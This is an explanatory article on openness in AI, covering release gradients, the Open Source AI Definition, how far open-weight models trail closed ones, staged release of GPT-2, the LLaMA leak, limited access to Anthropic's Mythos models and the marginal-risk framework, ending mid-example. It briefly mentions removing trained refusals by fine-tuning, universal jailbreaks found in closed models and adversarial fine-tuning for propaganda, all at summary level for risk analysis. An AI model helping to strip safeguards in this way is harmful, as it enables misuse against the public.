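# Why Openness in AI Is Contested: Staged Release, Open Weights and the Aims Openness Serves

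## What can be opened in an AI system

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which a developer lets other people use, inspect, change and pass on the parts of an AI system. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the finished model for anyone to download, and a few groups, many of them non-profit, also publish the data and code behind it. Supporters and opponents of openness argue from concerns about safety, privacy, civil rights, labour, competition and national security, and they often misunderstand one another because they have different parts of the system in mind.

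### How developers make and run a model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens (short pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that start random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and refuses some dangerous requests. Trained refusal is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop people from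 using a model to cause harm.

When training ends, the weights are a set of ordinary files. Anyone who has those files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, which engineers call self-hosting. The hardware needed depends largely on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model small enough to diagnose cassava leaves on a farmer's phone with no signal.

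Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical language, and somebody else might use the same technique to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a developer who offers it as a service. Distillation, which trains one model on many answers collected from another, requires only the other model's outputs. Keeping weights secret therefore does not fully protect a closed model from imitation.

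### What each part lets an outsider do

Much of the later discussion builds on a scheme by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a system into three overlapping groups: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it.

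Publishing a model's weights gives others the most direct power over it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, fine-tune it and study its internal computations, and the developer cannot take the files back.

Access to the training data lets an outsider check whether a model was trained on a particular book or a person's records, and whether some languages or groups rarely appear. It also lets them check whether the data include the questions from a well-known test, which would make the model's score on that test worthless. Solaiman noted that the datasets of large models are hard to analyse at scale and that few tools exist for doing so. Developers commonly withhold data on grounds of intellectual property, consent or privacy.

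Training code, including the code that cleans and selects the data, shows how the developer got from raw text to finished weights. Someone who also has the data and a large computing budget can use it to repeat the process with changes. Some developers also release checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, which researchers can use to see when an ability or a bias first appeared.

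Evaluation results show which tests the developer ran and how the model performed. Documentation, usually a technical report, covers the design, intended uses and known faults. Both are easy to publish, but readers have to take them largely on trust unless they also have access to the model or the data.

The licence determines what people are legally permitted to do with a released model. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows nearly any use, including commercial use, while others attach conditions. Moonshot released Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, under the permissive MIT licence with an added paragraph. That paragraph, which Willison reproduces, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name on its interface. The condition is mild, but it shows that a freely downloadable model can still carry obligations.

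### From closed service to full publication

Solaiman arranged releases along a gradient with six levels. The first is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use, such as Google's image generator Imagen at the time. The second is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The third is hosted access, where users type into a website or app and read the output. The fourth is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders connect their own software to the model and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer still sees the traffic and can cut off a user. The fifth is the downloadable system, which includes the weights but lacks other components, typically the training data. The sixth is the fully open system, in which every component is public, such as the BLOOM model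 that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

More open releases make outside audits and research easier, but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treated the choice between gated and public access as separate from the degree of openness, since a developer can restrict even a download to approved researchers. Those researchers can still pass the files on to others.

A weakness of the gradient is that it uses a single scale for both how closely outsiders can get at the model and what else the developer publishes about it, though the two can vary independently. A company could release its complete training data and keep the weights to itself, and the gradient would have no level for that. Solaiman acknowledged that the scheme does not capture every component. The gradient works best as a description of usual practice, in which developers open the model first and the data last, if ever.

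Among releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones tended to be closed. Size no longer separates the two groups as clearly. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in a general ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Mozilla, and open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) held the next four.

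### The dispute over "open source"

For software, "open source" has had a settled meaning for decades, and the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the definition. A program qualifies only if its developers supply the source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. It was unclear what that form was for an AI model. In October 2024, after two years of consultation, the Initiative released version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) summarised it as covering systems that people may freely use, study, modify and share.

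The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists four things a developer must share: the software that built the dataset, the software that trained the model, the resulting parameters, and all training data that the developer may legally share. People disagree about how to treat the remaining data. If data are public or for sale, the developer must say exactly where to get them. If nobody can share them, as with patient records, the developer must describe them in detail, including how they were collected. All Things Open reports that the test is whether a skilled person could use the description to build a comparable system.

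Some critics want all the data released, without exception. By the Initiative's account, they believe anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The law often lets developers train on material they may not redistribute. All Things Open gives the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which allow training on copyrighted works but not their redistribution. Medical records and much Indigenous knowledge raise similar obstacles. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, says in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that a single pass-or-fail standard is the wrong approach and that the Initiative should have helped to define a spectrum. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), from the think tank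 Open Future, welcomes the definition, mainly for its clear stance on what does not qualify, but calls for a broader process than one centred on open-source developers.

Of the four freedoms, the definition serves the freedom to modify a model better than the freedom to study one. The Initiative has a strong case on modification, because people who adapt a model nearly always start from the weights and add their own data. Missing training data are harder to justify when the aim is to study a model, and the Initiative itself grants that the data are important for that purpose. A novelist cannot learn from a description of a dataset, however careful, whether the developer copied a particular novel.

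Even this compromise requires more than most developers release. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative calls these results part of a learning process and does not certify models. Two years later, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. That count covers prominent releases, which are the ones most people use. Fully published models exist, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code.

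Critics call this mismatch "openwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because a company benefits from the reputation of open source while withholding important parts of its release. The company may gain goodwill and unpaid work from outside developers, and some laws set lighter duties for open-source systems. Meta is the usual example. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* contrasted Mark Zuckerberg's public enthusiasm for open-source AI with Meta's release of Llama under a modified licence, with nothing disclosed about the underlying data. The charge is fair when a company publishes only weights and calls the release "open source", but it has less force when the company calls it "open weights". Mozilla also uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights, and says so at the start.

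### Three releases compared

Two releases show how much "open" systems can differ. With Kimi K3, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the whole 5.9-trillion-token training set (Ai2, 2025). Interconnects' *Olmo 3* also lists code, checkpoints, training logs and a detailed report. The column for closed models follows Solaiman's account of API access, which covers only the model.

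| Part | Closed model behind an API | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Olmo 3 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Downloadable; 2.8 trillion parameters | Downloadable; 7 and 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints from each major phase |
| Training data | Withheld | Not among the released items that The Decoder lists | Published in full |
| Training code | Withheld | Some infrastructure code | Published, with training logs |
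| Evaluation results | The developer chooses what to publish; outsiders can run tests through the API | Developer's scores; outsiders can run tests on their own machines | Developer's scores; outsiders can also search the data for leaked test questions |
| Documentation | The developer chooses | Technical report | Detailed technical report |
| Licence | Terms of service | Moonshot's own licence | Apache 2.0 |

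With Olmo 3, a researcher can trace a step in the model's reasoning back to the text it came from, which is impossible with the other two. The tradeoff is lower capability. The larger Olmo 3 has roughly a ninetieth of Kimi K3's parameters, and Ai2 compared it with mid-sized open-weight models, which are well short of the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Neither Olmo 3 nor Kimi K3 is enough for someone who needs both a frontier model and its training data.

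### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a score that a closed model reached earlier. Recent estimates range from two to ten months.

Most recently, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. For every major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the 29 days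 since Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Lags on the day of release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

These figures measure the lag on the day an open-weight model is released, when it is shortest. The lag then grows daily until the next strong open-weight release, so an average over time will tend to be higher. The 93 days also measure only past lag and don't predict when an open-weight model will reach 368, where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood on 3 December.

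Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The error margins are wide. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5, which appeared three days later, 158.2 (range 155.4 to 165.8). These ranges overlap, and any conversion of points into months is uncertain too.

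On 30 November 2026, Hugging Face published an estimate, based on a composite ranking by AI World, that open models lag closed ones by two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months by fitting trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

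On public tests of general ability, three to five months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in late 2026. The larger estimates come mostly from different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions can end up in the training data. If developers of open-weight models do this more, public tests understate the gap. The private tests may also measure skills at which these models are weaker, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

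The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by skill. In the Hugging Face figures that 凤凰网 reports, Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, each solved 69% of the tasks on a software engineering test, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open-weight models below 10%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking. A composite score combines results across skills, and Interconnects objects that it squeezes too many error bars and weaknesses into one metric.

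The choice of closed models also affects the result. Raschka counted only closed models available to the public and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, which would make the distance to the true frontier longer. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis ranking lists Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so a weaker model may handle some requests. Their scores could understate what the underlying models can do.

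For some purposes the lag doesn't matter, because a model only has to be good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The claim about DeepSeek-R1 is surely an exaggeration, but buyers and attackers often care mainly about whether a model is useful enough.

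### The aims people attach to openness

Among the reasons for adopting open models, the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* names auditing, modification, data privacy, security, control and cost. The wider public debate involves these aims:

- safety, which some people pursue by withholding weights and others by letting more researchers examine them
- privacy, both for users and for those whose personal data went into training
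- civil rights, in particular the ability to inspect and contest automated decisions
- a voice for workers in the systems that their employers use
- competition among AI suppliers
- national independence from foreign companies and governments

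## Staged release and limited access

A developer that has doubts about a new model can release it in stages and watch how people use it, looking for harm before each new stage. It starts by giving access to a small group of users or by releasing a weaker version to everyone. Ideally, it writes down beforehand what evidence it would need to go further, then widens access if the evidence meets that condition and stops if it doesn't.

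Structured access means giving chosen users defined kinds of access to a model without giving them its weights. A security team might, for example, get answers to questions about hacking that the developer blocks for everybody else. Structured access can go on indefinitely, whereas a staged release follows a schedule that normally ends in general availability or publication. Someone who needs the weights, say to run the model on private records, may therefore never get them under structured access. People often confuse structured access with staged release because both begin with a short list of users.

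### GPT-2 in 2019

The full version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent text, which was new at the time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

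At that point OpenAI had not announced a schedule, but it had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported later that year that OpenAI had revised its position in May to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the four sizes and dates. OpenAI's earlier posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the first three. Irene Solaiman, who was at OpenAI in 2019, drew up the gradient of release four years later.

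| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final report and a stronger detector |

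While the larger versions were still private, OpenAI shared them with four research groups under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. The interface was an early form of structured access.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's output. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger sizes and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time, and the two larger versions' text around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. Hand-picking makes a model look better, so Kreps and McCain then used a script that only screened out common faults. On a ten-point credibility scale, the three sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and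 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

To test how attackers might misuse GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. If it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, that would therefore be good grounds for suspicion. The other two groups, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, were studying the model's biases and how well detectors work on fine-tuned output.

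OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had written in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If the detector errs equally often on human and generated text, a platform that checks a million human-written posts will wrongly flag about 50,000 at 95% accuracy and about 1,000 at 99.9%.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no clear evidence of people sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

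In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and published the full model. As one reason, it cited the small rise in credibility, 0.19 points over the 774-million version it had published three months earlier. This was an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already get. The argument is weaker when a developer applies it to its own staged releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Through a long enough series of small steps, a developer could publish a model it would have refused to release in one step. Measured from the May version, the rise in credibility was 0.84 points.

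OpenAI never set a measurable condition for releasing each larger version of GPT-2. Its May 2019 update listed factors such as ease of use, likely replication and demand for beneficial uses, but did not say what result would stop the release. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

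### What researchers objected to

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the initial reaction to the decision among academic language researchers as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, made the more substantial criticism that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources, while malicious groups could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already published. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad.

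Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that society must restrict destructive technologies such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones such as Photoshop lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. Zhang therefore thought publicity would protect people from GPT-2 better than secrecy. Zhang accepted a short delay in particularly dangerous cases if the developer committed to a release date. A fixed date would have reassured researchers, but it leaves the developer no room to cancel the release if the evidence turns out badly. Zhang's argument about awareness also doesn't apply to models that can break into computers, because knowing that software has a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

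Events partly supported the critics. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and it performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They reused much of another laboratory's published code, and Google provided the computing, so the low price depended on other people's openness. But replication was less reliable than the critics implied. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a copy that, according to *Addendum*, was significantly worse than the original. Leahy decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

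### The LLaMA leak in 2023

Meta tried to limit access in a different way in February 2023. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Approved users received the files themselves, so Meta could choose who got them first but had very little control after that.

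In early March somebody posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly over file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta filed takedown requests and that a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. Such requests could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Meta still defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

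Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meta's terms mainly restrained the people least likely to do harm. Stanford researchers, for instance, had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca but, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

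US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox (a closed environment where people can use a model without taking it away). They also acknowledged that the full model allows research that closed systems make harder. Their evidence of actual damage was thin, mainly automated conversations on Tinder and a chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. The leak is better evidence of how badly this kind of containment works than of how much harm follows when it fails.

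Such leaks become more likely as more people receive the files. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With four recipients, the number of GPT-2 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With 100 recipients, it is 63%. The 1% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern, and Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that more partners meant a greater chance of premature release. Keeping a model on the developer's servers avoids this problem only if the developer guards its own files. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, twelve days after Stability AI opened a hosted version and before it published the weights.

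### Limited releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants used the model through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, and nobody received the weights. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release, so outsiders could not tell whether the restriction was permanent or the first stage of a release.

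On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. It also said that Anthropic would need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's hacking skills before giving the public access. Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

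Fable 5's design partly explains the speed. It passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making a safeguard precise enough to stop attackers without obstructing defenders. Routing avoids much of that difficulty because the weaker model handles sensitive questions, whoever asks them. It is difficult to judge whether this met the condition of 2 June, because the announcement gave no test or score for deciding whether a safeguard was robust.

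The US government then used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the two-track arrangement was still in place in November. Fable 5.2 was on general release, while Mythos 5.2 was reserved for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through verification programmes. The general abilities have therefore reached the public through staged release, while the most dangerous ones remain under structured access.

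A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model as a hosted service. A twelve-day hosted stage, for example, could expose faults that ordinary customers run into while the developer still has time to cancel the release of the weights. It would be too short for much research into social effects, which Solaiman estimates generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

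### A proposal for tiers of openness

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own sequence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want common standards to govern such choices. The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and posted the paper to a research archive in February 2026. They propose that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety, which in practice gives four levels:

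- Most models could still have openly downloadable weights.
- For a frontier model that exceeds a defined risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users.
- Sandboxes would let researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights.
- Developers would not release a model at all if they could not do so safely.

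To place a model, evaluators would test what it can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping someone to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure. The developer would then have to make a safety case, an explicit argument that supports precise safety claims with evidence. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity and, where secrecy requires it, national security agencies. Developers would apply these standards when they release models. The proposal contains no numerical thresholds and gives no single body a veto. Legislators would decide whether testing should be mandatory.

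The argument for shared standards is persuasive because one developer's caution does little for the public if the next developer skips the tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give an example in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests. It deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, and released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

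The vetted download is the weakest level because it repeats the design that failed with LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards, which should lower the risk from each one. But a single leak still defeats the arrangement, and this second level is meant for models that have exceeded a risk threshold. Sandboxes are safer for such models, though less useful to researchers who need to alter the weights or take them elsewhere.

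### When waiting is worthwhile

A developer with a model ready to publish can release it today or wait another month. Waiting forgoes *b*, the good that people would have done with the model in that month. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause serious harm, *q* is the chance that another month of observation would reveal the danger in time, and *L* is the size of the loss, then waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *b*. For example, if *L* is a thousand times *b* and *p* is 2%, the expected benefit of waiting is 2*b* when *q* is 10%, which justifies the delay, but only 0.4*b* when *q* is 2%, which does not. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about staging because they estimate *q* differently. Waiting can also give others time to prepare, which reduces the loss even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

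Withholding a model prevents less harm when attackers can use a rival's instead. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders of staged release reply that they only want a temporary lead. This is a good answer when people can use the time to remove the danger, as with software flaws. Even then, the lead helps only if the flaws are fixed, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. The reply is weaker for GPT-2, where the delay produced useful research but no lasting defence against fake text.

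Early users may also fail to reveal rare harms, which makes *q* small. If a harm occurs once in a million uses, a trial has to cover about three million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Vetted defenders are unlikely to behave like criminals, and a smaller model may lack the ability that makes the larger one dangerous. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concedes that staged release may miss some uses and suggests that a neutral board choose a broader range of early users. For deliberate misuse, it is better to imitate the attacker, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such tests show how a model can be misused much faster than passive monitoring does, but they cover only the attacks that testers think of.

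Letting a developer choose early users raises questions of fairness as well as evidence. Large companies can get months of exclusive use, and three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run cloud services that offered Mythos Preview to the other participants. Researchers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Anthropic can reply that it had reason to start with these organisations, since it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners in the June group could affect more than 100 million people. That justifies giving them priority, but it isn't a reason for the developer alone to decide who qualifies. The neutral board would help too, because auditors would no longer risk losing access by displeasing the company. Solaiman and colleagues suggested another improvement, which is to vet researchers once and then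 give them access to several models on the same terms.

Publishing weights is irreversible, however cautious the developer was beforehand, so some people doubt that staging is useful at all. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be suspended only because they ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the suspension order could not have retrieved them. OpenAI published weights at every stage of GPT-2's release, so it could have stopped at the 774-million-parameter model but could not have withdrawn it and returned to the 355-million-parameter one. But irreversibility is also a good reason to host a model before publishing its weights, because the developer can still correct mistakes found while hosting it. This works only if the developer is prepared to cancel publication, which outsiders could check if the developer publicly stated a condition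 for cancelling.

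## How much misuse risk published weights add

Staging a release postpones the decision to publish a model's weights. A developer that later publishes them gives up most of its means of dealing with misuse. How much this matters depends on what attackers could have done without the weights, which is difficult to measure.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, block a customer who is building malware, add a filter when somebody gets round the old one, and shut the model down. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart: more people can access them, users can customise them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot monitor their use. The first three also provide most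 of the benefits, so it is hard to remove the risk without losing those benefits.

In practice, some control over a model remains after its weights are published. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own, so many users go through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies. Download sites can also stop offering a model. Neither measure affects someone who already has a copy and runs it privately.

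A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Closed models have faults too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But a company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once.

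Users can also remove safeguards trained into published weights, such as refusals. Most attackers don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable person can alter a model and share the result. A useful risk assessment therefore has to cover what a model can do without its refusals. It also has to allow for later improvements, since outsiders can keep training a published model and connecting it to better tools for years.

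### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance of harm without it:

marginal risk = P(harm if the weights are published) − P(harm if they are not)

A model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens may add little misuse risk if the same information is on the internet, while a model with modest abilities may add a lot if it makes a difficult crime easy.

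The framework comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. The 25 authors included people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open-weight models. They tried it out on two kinds of misuse, the automated search for software flaws and the making of fake sexual images of real people. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources. Lone hackers and state agencies both search for software flaws, while fake sexual images come mainly from individuals and online groups.
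2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Hackers have used automated tools to find flaws for many years. People were making fake images with Photoshop and face-swapping software, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000.
3. Establish what defences exist. Organisations protect their software in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. Online platforms can take down known images, but the software for making them runs on ordinary devices and is already widespread.
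4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used them to automate the search for flaws. With images there had been several real incidents, because people had adapted open models to depict particular victims and non-experts could then use the adapted versions.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them. It is too late to stop the spread of image models in general, but authorities can act against versions built for abuse and against distribution of the images.
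6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The hacking assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual imagery. They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. The danger the earlier studies described could still have been real, but the studies alone had not shown that open models increased it.

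The verdict on hacking is now out of date, because it depended on the assumptions in the sixth step and models have since become much better at hacking. The steps are still useful, though developers often do the first one incompletely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These assumptions greatly affect the estimated risk, because a model that makes an amateur far more capable may give an intelligence agency almost no additional help.

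### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and wants to know how publishing its weights would affect the chance of a major attack on a hospital network in the next year. In this example, with invented numbers, the chance is 3% if the developer keeps the model private and 5% if it publishes the weights, so the marginal risk is 2 percentage points.

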